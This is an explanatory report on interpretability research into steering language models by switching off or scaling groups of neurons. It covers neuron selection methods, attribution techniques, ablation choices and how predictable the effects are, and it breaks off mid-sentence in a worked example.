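# Steering a model by altering groups of neurons, and how predictable the results are

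## Neurons, neuron groups and what counts as a predictable change

Neuron steering changes what a trained neural network does by altering some of its internal units while it runs. A researcher picks a small group of neurons in a language model, switches them off or turns them up, and compares the output with the unaltered model's output. The model's stored weights don't change, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the alteration stops. The technique comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. It partly tests understanding, since someone who knows what a group of neurons does should be able to predict the effect of switching it off. It may also become a way to control models. Both uses depend on prediction. A change in output proves little by itself, because severe enough damage to a model's internals will change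 the output somehow.

The practice is older than today's chatbots. Neurons were the first units researchers used to interpret deep networks, according to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The early work it lists includes a 2017 paper by Radford and colleagues that introduced the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a text model that tracked whether the writing was favourable or unfavourable. Between 2018 and 2020, Bau and colleagues switched units on and off in image generators and looked at what changed in the pictures. Neither line of work used transformers, the networks behind current language models, and what "switching a neuron off" means in a transformer depends on the details of the network.

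### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It does this in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a freely downloadable Meta model that appears throughout this research, has 32. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that a verb can agree with a subject ten words back. It also has a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons and processes each token position separately.

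Neither block overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running sum of vectors, one vector per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it by a rule that amounts to

r(i) = r(i−1) + attention(i) + MLP(i),

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i and r(0) is the vector that stands for the token itself. Every block takes its input from this sum and adds its result back.

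After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens, where z_t is the logit of t. The relative probability of two tokens therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Lyon", "Paris" is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4), and raising the logit of "Lyon" by 2 makes them equally probable. If the difference is 10, the same increase still leaves "Paris" about 3,000 times as probable as "Lyon". The same alteration can therefore change one answer and leave another apparently unchanged.

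### What one neuron computes

Most current open models use gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe them one at a time, which is the convenient view here. Let x be the residual stream at one token position, after a normalisation step that fixes its scale. The neuron computes a single number, its activation:

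a(x) = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

and adds the vector a(x)·w to the residual stream. Training fixes three vectors for each neuron, all as long as x. The gate vector g and the input vector u determine what the neuron responds to, and the output vector w determines what it adds. The dot product g·x is large when x points the same way as g. SiLU is the function SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. For large positive z it is almost z itself, for very negative z it is almost zero, and just below zero it dips slightly, to about −0.28 at its lowest.

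For example, suppose g·x = 3 and u·x = 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 copies of w. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts 5.7 copies of w. If g·x is −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, so the gate is shut and the neuron contributes almost nothing for any ordinary value of u·x.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the name "John", for instance when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it always adds a positive multiple of −w. Anyone who assumed that turning up the neuron adds more of w would predict the wrong direction. Arora and colleagues therefore include the activation's sign in a neuron's label, so L23/N8079- means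 neuron 8079 in layer 23 at negative activations.

Multiplying a neuron's activation a(x) by a scaling factor s changes the residual stream at that point by exactly (s − 1)·a(x)·w. Setting s = 0 removes the neuron's contribution, and s = 2 doubles it. Researchers also replace the activation with other neutral values, such as its average. The change to the residual stream can be calculated without an experiment, but its full effect on the output is harder to predict. Part of the effect reaches the logits directly and is easy to estimate from w. The rest comes through the later layers, where attention blocks and gated neurons respond to the altered residual stream in ways that no simple formula captures.

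### Forming a group

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or about 459,000 in all. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is the practical reason for working with groups. In this report, a neuron group is any set of neurons that a researcher chooses to alter together. The network has no built-in boundaries between groups, so which neurons belong to one depends on the researcher's criterion.

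One criterion for grouping neurons is shared activity. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting kinds of text and keeps the neurons whose activations differ most. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that used a contrast of this kind, the "localizer", borrowed from brain imaging. The study found neurons that mattered for language tasks, but its results for reasoning were mixed. A known problem with this approach is that some neurons have very large activations on almost any text, so a search for large differences tends to select them. Disabling them harms the model in general. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that such outliers could explain the apparent discovery of a "language network".

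A researcher can also group neurons by what their descriptions have in common. Language models now write these descriptions from the passages on which a neuron is most active. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt rates the descriptions at or slightly above human quality and reports using them to study why models in 2024 often said that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Arora and colleagues used descriptions to sort neurons involved in answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They began with 257 neurons that seemed to contribute to the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and arranged those in six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Such descriptions cover when a neuron is active and may miss what it adds, as with the "John" neuron, whose automatic description does not mention John.

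The remaining criterion for grouping neurons is their joint effect on an output. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) took ten million passages and estimated which neurons most influenced the model's predicted next token in each. They linked neurons that were influential in the same passages more often than chance would explain, then divided the resulting network into clusters. One cluster contains six neurons in six different layers and, after the article "an", favours words that begin with a vowel.

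*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for grouping and describing neurons, uses shared inputs as well as shared effects. It scores each pair of neurons on how far the same input words drive both (A) and how far both push the same outputs (B), then combines the scores as 2AB/(A + B), which falls to zero if either score does. This is meant to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, because the effects of altering them together would partly cancel out.

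The three criteria may select different neurons. Groups chosen by effect have an advantage in prediction because the choice already uses the output. Testing them on the same texts used to choose them risks circularity, which Shilov and colleagues avoided by testing their clusters on ten million additional passages.

### Superposition, learned features and steering vectors

For several years, most of the field thought neurons were a poor place to start. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The usual evidence was that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on unrelated inputs. Anthropic gave two examples: a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responded to the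 faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project of the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction spread over many neurons and lets the directions overlap a little. This is feasible because a space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Interference between concepts stays tolerable as long as few are present at once. If each neuron holds part of many concepts, switching one off removes part of all of them, and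 the side effects will look arbitrary. Cammarata now rejects this account of neural networks. The dispute, which inneratom-ai (2026) joined in November with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, is ongoing.

Researchers who accepted superposition looked for better units. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a long list of candidate directions, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation vector h as

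h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and nearly all the strengths f are zero on any given token. Each direction is a learned feature. Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which was which scored the features as far more interpretable than the neurons. To steer with a feature, a researcher raises its strength f, which adds more of d to the activations. Arora and colleagues point out the cost: the second network only approximates the first, and what it fails to rebuild remains as an error term that nobody can interpret.

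A steering vector is a vector v that the researcher adds to the whole residual stream, without using a dictionary, so that r becomes r + c·v for a chosen strength c. A common way to compute v is to take the average residual stream on texts that show a trait and subtract the average on texts that lack it. The push is the same at every token where the researcher applies it. When the researcher scales a neuron instead, the size of the push depends on a(x), so there is hardly any push where the gate is shut. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. In principle, this gating should help confine a change to the relevant text, but the advantage disappears if the neuron is also active on irrelevant text.

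### Four tests of a prediction

In October 2023 Anthropic described its features as "a targeted way to steer models" and said that activating one changes behaviour "in predictable ways". "Predictable" could mean at least four things here, and in practice a change can be predictable in one sense but not in another.

In a hypothetical case, an office uses a language model to draft emails, and the drafts have too many exclamation marks. A researcher finds a group of neurons that seems to promote exclamation marks and predicts that switching it off will reduce them. It does, but the model also drops exclamation marks that are needed elsewhere. When asked for the factorial of 5 in mathematical notation, it writes "5" instead of "5!", and in computer code it writes "=" instead of "!=", the sign for "not equal". The researcher correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not that it would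 extend to mathematics and code.

The first test, and the easiest to pass, is whether the probability of the chosen output moves in the predicted direction. A guess between up and down is right about half the time, so a correct prediction on one example is weak evidence.

The content of a change is what appears instead. For the emails, the natural prediction is a full stop. If a row of smiling faces appeared, that prediction would be wrong, but the predicted direction would still be correct. In real cases the content can be quite specific, as when Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group on the Dallas question and the model named the capital of another state. That is what should happen if the group supplies the state and other neurons supply the idea of a capital. A general loss of ability would more likely have produced something other than a capital.

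Researchers measure the size of a change as a change in a token's probability, as a difference in logits, or as a KL divergence, which compares the whole list of next-token probabilities before and after. If p is the list before and q the list after, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p·log(p/q), and it is zero when the lists are identical. Shilov and colleagues removed their six "an" neurons on 8,000 passages that ended in that article. The median divergence was 4.99, and the probability of the model's original first choice changed by an average of 0.42, from an average starting value of 0.57. After "Diagnostic services play an", the most likely next word went from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, so the effect is specific to these six. Shilov and colleagues measured these sizes after the fact, however, and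 to pass the test a researcher would have to name a figure or range before running the model.

Scope is the range of inputs and behaviours that the change affects, including those it should not affect. Han and colleagues measured it across 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They took the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, replaced their activations with values from a version of the problem that has a different answer, and tested the model on the other tasks. When the neurons were chosen for a language task, accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% in formal, physical and social reasoning. The effect was less selective for neurons chosen for physical reasoning, where accuracy fell by 16.0% within that domain and 4.1% outside it.

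Accuracy is a coarse measure of these changes, since a model can keep its score on a reasoning test while its wording, tone or punctuation shifts. The email researcher could have run all 46 tasks and missed the factorial. A prediction about scope is therefore tested only on the inputs someone checks, and it should specify beforehand which inputs ought to get the same responses as before.

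## Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so a researcher has to find the few that matter for a given behaviour. The most direct test is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but gives one neuron the activation it had on the second. If "are" becomes less likely and "is" more likely, the neuron carries some of the information about whether the noun is singular or plural. Each neuron needs its own run for each pair of prompts, so testing all of them on 300 pairs would take about 138 million runs. Even that would miss some neurons, because several may do the same job. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of their six "an" neurons does almost no damage.

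The usual solution is to score every neuron with a quicker method, then test only the highest-scoring ones. The quickest scores to compute are simple averages, and the slowest methods take more than a minute of computing for each prompt.

### Activity and written descriptions

The simplest score compares average activations on two sets of prompts, P with the behaviour and Q without it:

d = (mean of a over P) − (mean of a over Q).

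The prompts needn't match word for word, and the calculation needs only ordinary runs of the model. But the score measures only what a neuron responds to, and Han and colleagues point out that many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the choice of verb. Choosing neurons by the size of their activations is no better. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tried this with 100 neurons at a time on three models and four language tasks. Accuracy moved by at most 2% in the intended direction, and sometimes moved the other way.

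Searching written descriptions of neurons also takes little effort once someone has produced them for the model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gave each neuron two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative, and used the one that matched the sign of the neuron's activation on the prompt.

As with the "John" neuron, though, the automatic descriptions can miss a neuron's role. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", and listed each neuron's descriptions. The top neuron at the subject noun, L19/N12056, has descriptions that mention the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers read the passages themselves and found that it responds to English plural subjects with negative activations. The top neuron just before the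 verb, L30/N11158, has descriptions about "it", "may" and a Cyrillic word, but the researchers judged it to be a neuron for singular nouns and pronouns. Searching the descriptions for "plural" would miss both neurons, though it would find the second-ranked neuron at the noun, L17/N4140, whose description mentions the plural suffix.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Gradient methods estimate what activation patching would show, without a separate run for each neuron. Let m be the quantity to explain, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as a neuron's activation a changes. One backward pass, a calculation that works back through the network from the output, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the original prompt x and the contrasting prompt x′ gives a score:

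score = (a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂m/∂a.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The score is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the neuron seems to contribute about one logit to the preference for "are". A neuron that detected plurals just as well but had a gradient of zero would score zero. This method, attribution patching, takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

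Researchers who have no matched pairs can replace a(x′) with zero, which leaves gradient times activation. Shilov and colleagues used this score to build their clusters, with m as the log probability of the model's most likely next token. As a check, they ranked neurons on arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included 61% to 93% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to those tasks by a different method. Shilov and colleagues used the absolute value of the score, so a high rank doesn't show whether a neuron supports the prediction or works against it, and predicting the direction of an effect requires the sign.

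The typical failure comes from using the gradient at a single point. In the example above, suppose that m stops rising once the activation passes 2. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, although lowering its activation to 0.5 would reduce m by 0.6. Such errors can accumulate over many layers. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, an older model, the correlation between the two methods was 0.006, which is practically zero. This figure is for the MLP's combined output rather than individual neurons, so it doesn't apply directly to neuron rankings.

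Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at n points between the two activations:

score = (a(x) − a(x′)) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂a, evaluated at a(x′) + (k/n)(a(x) − a(x′)) for k = 1 to n.

In the example, the gradient is 0.4 for the first three-fifths of the path and zero for the rest. The average is therefore 0.24, and 2.5 × 0.24 gives the correct change of 0.6. The method needs the same data as before, but a separate backward pass for each point. Arora and colleagues used 10 points and found the method noisy and still somewhat imprecise. They also list several versions in current use. Some vary the neuron's activation directly, while others vary the input, which changes the activation as a result. Two studies that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore have calculated different things.

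### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass because it simplifies the network for the purpose of calculating gradients. The researcher runs the model on a prompt as usual and records the values of its nonlinear parts: the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the factor σ(g·x) inside each neuron. The backward pass then treats these values as constants. The score has the same form as in attribution patching, with the gradient taken from the frozen network:

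score = (a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂m_frozen/∂a.

Freezing makes most of the network linear, and a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so there is no need to average it over a path. The gated neurons are still nonlinear, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. With σ(g·x) frozen at a value s, a neuron computes s(g·x)(u·x). If its activation is 5.7, gradient times input assigns a credit of 5.7 to the path through g and another 5.7 to the path through u, which is twice the activation. The "half rule" corrects this by dividing the gradient by two at each such product. Without it, the credit would double every time a path passed through an MLP.

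In the test on GPT-2 Large, Jafari and colleagues found that RelP raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956. But because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which positions a later attention block attends to.

### The agreement benchmark

Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients and RelP on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of sentences from Marks and colleagues. The simplest set pairs "The parents" with "The parent". Others put words between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must choose "have" even though another noun comes just before the verb. For each set, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 other pairs.

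The tests measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb depends on the chosen group, which the researchers call a circuit, C. They ablate neurons by setting them to their average activation. Let m(M) be the mean logit difference in the intact model, m(∅) the difference with everything ablated, m(C) the difference when only the circuit still works, and m(rest) the difference when everything except the circuit still works. Then

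faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 5 and the fully ablated model has a difference of 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the network gives 1.4 without the circuit, completeness is 0.1. Completeness is more useful to someone who plans to switch off a group, because it measures how much of the behaviour would survive. A group can have a faithfulness of 1 and still have a completeness well above 0 if other neurons can do the same job.

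Earlier studies often treated MLP outputs as "neurons", but each coordinate of an MLP output mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues scored the activations of the hidden units instead. With integrated gradients, this gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, with similar faithfulness and completeness. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, which matched learned features. RelP also outperformed integrated gradients when the researchers used only the original sentences, without their contrasting partners.

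The 200 includes a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. The held-out sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences. The experiment gives strong evidence that a small group of neurons controls the choice between "are" and "is" in such sentences, but it didn't test what else those neurons do.

RelP's advantage also depends on the setting. Arora and colleagues ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers larger parts of a model, such as attention heads and whole MLPs. A method's score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08, a version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10, and random selection averaged 0.74.

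*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the ranking by training, which takes more compute. Each step draws a random group size k, leaves roughly the top k components alone and replaces the others with their values from the contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The first step amounts to attribution patching, and training continues for thousands more. The method leads the benchmark's public ranking with 5.6 points against 1.95 for the runner-up. Those points come from a different measure, which gives most weight to circuits containing a large share of the model, so even a random ordering earns about 0.25. The lead is therefore weak evidence of how well the method finds the small groups that researchers use for steering. The same paper proposes a second measure that gives small groups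 more weight.

### Neurons that hinder a task

Most studies keep only the neurons with the highest positive scores. Li and colleagues also kept the neurons with the most negative scores, which should make a correct answer less likely. They turned four tasks, including sentiment classification and commonsense reasoning, into multiple-choice questions with four options. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, to reduce the influence of lucky guesses. They applied integrated gradients to the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, using five example questions per task, and discarded neurons that helped on one example and hindered on another. This left 100 "good" and 100 "bad" neurons for each task.

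Bad neurons can be as useful for control as good ones. In LLaMA 2 7B, a 2023 model, switching off the bad neurons raised accuracy by an average of 10.8% relative to its starting value, and doubling the good neurons raised it by 14.3%. Doubling the bad neurons lowered accuracy by 44.6%, slightly more than the 42.1% drop from switching off the good ones.

A mixture of good and bad neurons did better still, with a gain of 16.7% from 100 neurons. But Li and colleagues reported the best result from mixtures ranging from all good to all bad in steps of 10%. Since that range included each kind alone, the best result could hardly be worse than either. The labels are also specific to a task. Enhancing neurons for commonsense reasoning could make sentiment classification worse, and vice versa.

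### Searching for a sufficient set

A group of high-scoring neurons may not be able to produce a behaviour by itself. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) search for a set of units that is sufficient for an output, meaning that holding those units at fixed values preserves the output when the rest of the prompt changes. They first make small edits to a prompt and record each unit's activation and estimated contribution on every version. They then fix units one at a time, starting with the largest contributor, at 6.5 times the highest activation they recorded. They keep a unit only if it raises precision, the share of edited prompts that still give the original output. They stop adding units when precision reaches 90%, then remove any that the set doesn't need.

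On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the search found sets averaging 1.5 units for sentiment classification and 2.8 for completing factual statements, with precision of about 92% and 93%. Fixing the ten units with the highest attribution gave precision of only 31% and 50%. Part of this advantage follows from the method, since the search continues until precision is high. Yu and colleagues also ran a more independent test, using a set of units they had derived from Chinese prompts. When they fixed those units while the model completed English prompts, it continued in Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 15% when they fixed the five units with the highest attribution.

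These "neurons" belong to a replacement model, which other researchers trained to imitate the original with components that are easier to interpret, so they are closer to learned features than to the original model's hidden units. A unit that forces an output when set to 6.5 times its recorded maximum activation may not be what normally produces that output. The search takes about 44 seconds per prompt on eight GPUs, on top of 38 seconds for the attribution, and may not find the smallest possible set.

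### An audit of seven selectors

Researchers need a way to tell which of the many available methods find components that matter. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven selectors on five open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each selector ranked every "neuron" in the model. The researchers then set the lowest-ranked neurons to zero, which should do little harm. In a separate test, they set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, which should do a great deal of harm.

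They define a neuron as one row of a weight matrix, in the attention blocks as well as the MLPs. Some rows correspond to neurons in the usual sense. Every hidden unit has one row for its gate vector g and another for its input vector u, and setting either row to zero makes the unit's activation zero. Other rows, such as those in attention blocks, don't correspond to a hidden unit.

The damage measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens,

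perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The audit also measured rank stability, the correlation between a selector's ranking from 8 sample texts and its ranking from 128. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the lowest-ranked 30% of rows set to zero:

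| Selector | Rank stability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Consensus of LRP and integrated gradients | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

RelP's rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older attribution method. The consensus selector combines the rankings from LRP and integrated gradients.

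Mean activation gave almost the same ranking every time, but the rows it ranked as dispensable were essential. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 139,874 is worse than giving every token the same probability. The consensus was less stable but far more accurate, although a perplexity of 66 still means considerable damage. A repeatable ranking is therefore poor evidence that a selector has found the right components.

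A selector might succeed merely by choosing the right layers. To check this, Eswar and colleagues used a layer-matched control, which sets the same number of rows in each layer to zero but picks the rows at random. Integrated gradients did much better than its control, with a perplexity of 97.8 against 1,301. LRP did worse than its control, with 830 against 459, so on this model it seems to have been no better than chance at picking dispensable rows within a layer.

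LRP did much better when the target was a specific behaviour. The researchers scored rows by how much they favoured complying over refusing on harmful requests, compared with benign ones, and set the top few per cent to zero. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows selected by LRP, integrated gradients or their consensus raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. Refusal averaged about 27% with LRP's layer-matched control, so the particular rows mattered as well as their layers.

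LRP and integrated gradients nevertheless selected largely different rows to install this refusal. Of all the rows that appeared in either method's top 1%, only 3–6% appeared in both, compared with about 0.5% for LRP and a random selection. A selected group may be only one of many that would work, so its success is limited evidence about what causes the behaviour. The edits also affected more requests than intended. On a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

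No method was best in every case. Integrated gradients induced more refusal than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods were about even on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

### Choosing a method and a group size

RelP or attribution patching is a sensible first choice for most purposes, with matched prompts if the behaviour allows them. Activation differences and written descriptions can suggest candidates, but a group chosen only by them needs more testing. WASD suits the narrower problem of forcing a particular output. With any method, the researcher should use the scores only to make a shortlist, and then alter those neurons in the real model.

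*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a good example of this procedure in a study of how a model compares numbers. The researchers ranked neurons in two MLP layers by attribution patching on one set of examples. On a separate set, they froze the top neurons and compared the effect with that of freezing two random groups of the same size. Their final group contained the 12 neurons that were in the top 20 for both versions of the task. Random groups should come from the same layers as the selected neurons, as the selector audit shows. It also helps to remove neurons that score highly on almost any text. Shilov and colleagues excluded 17 of these "always on" neurons.

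Different methods are more likely to agree on the members of a small group than a large one. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia 1B, a small research model. All 18 neurons that remained after further causal tests were in the top 35 of both rankings. Two implementations of RelP agreed on 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024, so most members of a group of a thousand may depend on details of the code.

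Altering too few neurons produces only part of the possible effect. On commonsense questions, Li and colleagues lowered the accuracy of LLaMA 2 7B by 17% with 10 neurons, 43% with 50 and 50% with 100. Altering another 400 neurons increased the drop by only about two percentage points. When they raised accuracy instead, the gain was largest with 150 to 200 neurons and slightly smaller with 500. The number of neurons at which the effect levels off varies with the behaviour, from six for words after "an" to about 200 for verb agreement, so it is worth measuring that number on held-out prompts for each behaviour and altering no more neurons than that.

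Sometimes the curve may not flatten at any convenient group size. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Their search may have missed some groups, but some behaviours may also depend on too many neurons for any small group to control.

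## Switching neurons off, scaling them, and a worked example

After shortlisting neurons, a researcher has to decide how to alter them. "Switching off" a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero, but there are other ways to silence a neuron and several ways to turn one up. These methods are suited to different questions, and for some neurons they give different results.

### Eight ways to change an activation

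In the table, a(x) is a neuron's activation on input x, and D is a collection of reference texts. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

| Operation | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the neuron adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | average of a(d) over texts d in D | How much depends on the activation differing from its average? |
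| Resampled ablation | a(x′), for another input x′ | How much depends on the neuron responding to this input rather than another? |
| Peak-centred ablation | most common value of a(d) in D | What happens if the neuron stays at its resting value? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant c with the lowest average loss | How much harm is unavoidable if the neuron can't respond to its input? |
| Clamping | a constant c of the researcher's choice | Can the neuron force an output, whatever the input? |
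| Scaling | s·a(x) | What if the neuron did more, or less, of what it is doing here? |
| Adding a constant | a(x) + c | What does the output vector do, even where the neuron is inactive? |

The five ablations are meant to remove information about the input, whereas clamping, scaling and adding a constant are mainly ways to steer. Yu and colleagues, for example, clamped units at 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. If w is a neuron's output vector, adding c to the neuron's activation adds c·w to the residual stream wherever the researcher applies it, which amounts to using w as a steering vector.

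Most gated neurons often have activations near zero, because a shut gate leaves the activation close to zero. But some neurons are active on almost every token. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. During training, the later layers always received about 5w from this neuron, and they may have come to depend on that constant amount. Setting the activation to zero removes both the constant 5w and the variation around it, which carries the information. If the model then fails, the researcher can't tell which loss caused the failure. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, so it removes only the variation. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation for their main tests of verb agreement and reported zero ablation separately, since zero may put the model in a state that it never normally reaches.

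The average can be just as unnatural. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 6 on the other half, its average is 3, a value it never takes. Setting a group of neurons to their averages also makes neurons that are never active together partly active at the same time.

Peak-centred ablation instead sets each unit to its most common value. To find that value, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, sorted each unit's activations into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest bin. They reasoned that ablation does harm by removing information and by adding "noise" as it moves the model away from its usual internal states. A better constant should reduce the noise and leave only the loss of information.

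They tested this by ablating randomly chosen units. Mistral 7B, an open language model, normally predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half the units ablated, accuracy fell to 51.3% using peak values, 49.7% using averages and 48.0% using zeros. Resampling lowered accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%, depending on the kind of random text that supplied the new values. A resampled activation is a value the model really produces, but it comes from a different text, so it may introduce false information as well as remove true information.

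The ranking didn't hold in every model. In an image model, the three constants performed about equally well, and in RoBERTa, an older text model, the peak did worst once the researchers had ablated 90% of the units. The units were parts of attention blocks, and most had activations spread evenly around zero. Zero should work well for units like these, so the gap could be wider for MLP neurons whose activations are rarely near zero.

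Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed, chooses the constant by its results:

c = the value that minimises the average loss of the model with a(x) set to c.

Optimal ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that raises the loss least on a chosen set of texts. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.5 and optimal ablation raises it by only 0.1, most of the neuron's apparent importance came from the choice of zero. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation. It takes more work because the researcher has to search for the constant, and the result depends on the texts used.

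The choice of operation matters a great deal for showing that a model depends on a neuron, but less for simply steering its output. To show dependence, it is worth running both zero and mean ablation, because a result that appears with only one of them may come from the replacement value.

### The trap of negative activations

Scaling strengthens or weakens the neuron's existing effect. As with the "John" neuron, doubling a negative activation pushes further away from w. For example, a neuron at −4 subtracts four copies of w, and at −8 it subtracts eight.

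"Turning the neuron up" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean scaling, adding or clamping. For the neuron at −4, scaling by 2 doubles the existing push, adding 4 switches the neuron off, and clamping at 4 reverses the push. If the activation were positive, all three could increase it.

Some gated neurons have positive activations on some texts and negative ones on others. Doubling such a neuron's activation pushes towards w when the activation is positive and away from w when it is negative. If a researcher averages the results over many texts, the two effects may cancel, and the neuron will seem to have no effect. Researchers can avoid this by recording the activation's sign on every prompt and analysing the positive and negative cases separately.

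### One neuron by hand

A small example shows how an activation turns into a change in the answer. The model stores a fixed vector U_t for each token t in its vocabulary, and the token's logit is

z_t = (U_t·r)/ρ,

where r is the final residual stream and ρ is a normalisation factor that depends on the overall size of r. Since r is a sum, each neuron has its own share of every logit. With a scaling factor s, the neuron's direct contribution is

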